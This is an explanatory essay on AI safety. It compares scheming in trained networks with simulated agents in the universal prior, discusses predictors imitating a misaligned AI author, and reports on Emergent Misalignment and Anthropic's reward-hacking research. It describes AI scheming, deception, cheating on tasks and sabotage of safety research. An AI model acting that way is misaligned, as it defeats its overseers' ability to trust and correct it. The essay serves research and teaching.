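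*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of counting arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". For learning to add, the measured bias towards simple functions is a strong reason. Measuring the bias for goals would be much harder, because researchers can write a function of seven inputs as 128 bits but have no comparable way to list the goals a large network might have.

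### What the two arguments share

Belrose and Pope think the literature on scheming grew out of Christiano's speculation about Solomonoff induction, and object that neural networks "look nothing like this". Carlsmith also calls the relevance of the universal-prior argument to present networks "extremely unclear". Still, the scheming and universal-prior arguments have a similar structure. In both, an agent with its own goal explains the data in fewer bits than the intended solution, and its later change of behaviour adds nothing to the description because it follows from that goal. More training data of the same kind then can't distinguish the agent from the intended solution.

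They differ in what they need besides this:

| | Simulated agents in the universal prior | A schemer in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | In a world that a program computes | In the network's own computation |
| Where it comes from | Evolution under simple laws | Small changes during training |
| How it knows what to output | It guesses who uses the prior and what their data look like | It receives the inputs and has learned what its trainers want |
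| What makes it short | Simple physics and the anthropic update | A simple goal, added to knowledge that any good model needs |
| Computation it needs | Enough to run a civilisation | Some extra planning |

A schemer doesn't need an output channel, because the network's output already depends on its reasoning. It also doesn't have to choose among a million possible targets or care about other universes, so most objections to Christiano's agents don't apply to it. However, a schemer has to arise through gradient descent, while Christiano's agents have some weight in the universal prior from the start.

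### Predicting a misaligned author

A language model that has only learned to predict text can produce harmful output without having any goals, if it predicts what an author with goals would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers people who use such a model to get text that nobody has written yet, such as a brilliant scientific paper from the future. A good prediction depends on who could have written the text. That author may be an AI system, possibly a misaligned one, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

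Suppose a user asks a predictor for an exceptionally good scientific paper, and the predictor gives a 10% chance to futures in which superhuman AI writes most science and 90% to futures in which people still do. Suppose also that such an AI would produce a paper this good half the time, and people once in 1,000 times. Given that the paper exists, the probability of an AI author is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0009), or about 98%. If half of those AI systems are misaligned, the user has about an even chance of getting a paper as a misaligned AI would write it. Asking for a more impressive paper raises this chance, because it rules out more of the human authors.

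The paper describes a test in which a model seemed to infer that an article had an AI author. The model may have done so because the text it had already produced looked machine-written, or because the phrase "This article was written by" came unusually late. The paper adds that even a predictor that isn't superintelligent could do harm by roughly predicting what a malign superintelligence would write. The method is safe only if misaligned AI is unlikely to exist anyway, in which case people need the method less.

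Cleo Nardo's post *Prosaic misalignment from the Solomonoff Predictor* (2022) argues that unlimited computation wouldn't prevent this more ordinary kind of misalignment. A Solomonoff predictor would output what a misaligned author would write whenever such an author was the most probable one, even if no simulated civilisation interfered and the intended hypothesis had all the weight. It would also imitate that author better than any language model could.

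Like Christiano's agents, this author has goals, and a predictor without goals passes on its words. But the author belongs to a plausible future of our own world and doesn't need to know that anyone is predicting it. Its probability comes from ordinary evidence about who writes what, so it doesn't depend on the anthropic update or the length of a pointer.

Experiments suggest that something like this happens in trained models. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. A natural explanation is that only the original examples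 taught the model to write as a malicious assistant would.

Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the sabotage, even though the model still cheated. Here too, the model's wider behaviour depended on what the cheating implied about the character it was playing. Both groups could trace the misaligned behaviour to examples or rewards they had chosen, without needing a simulated world to explain it.
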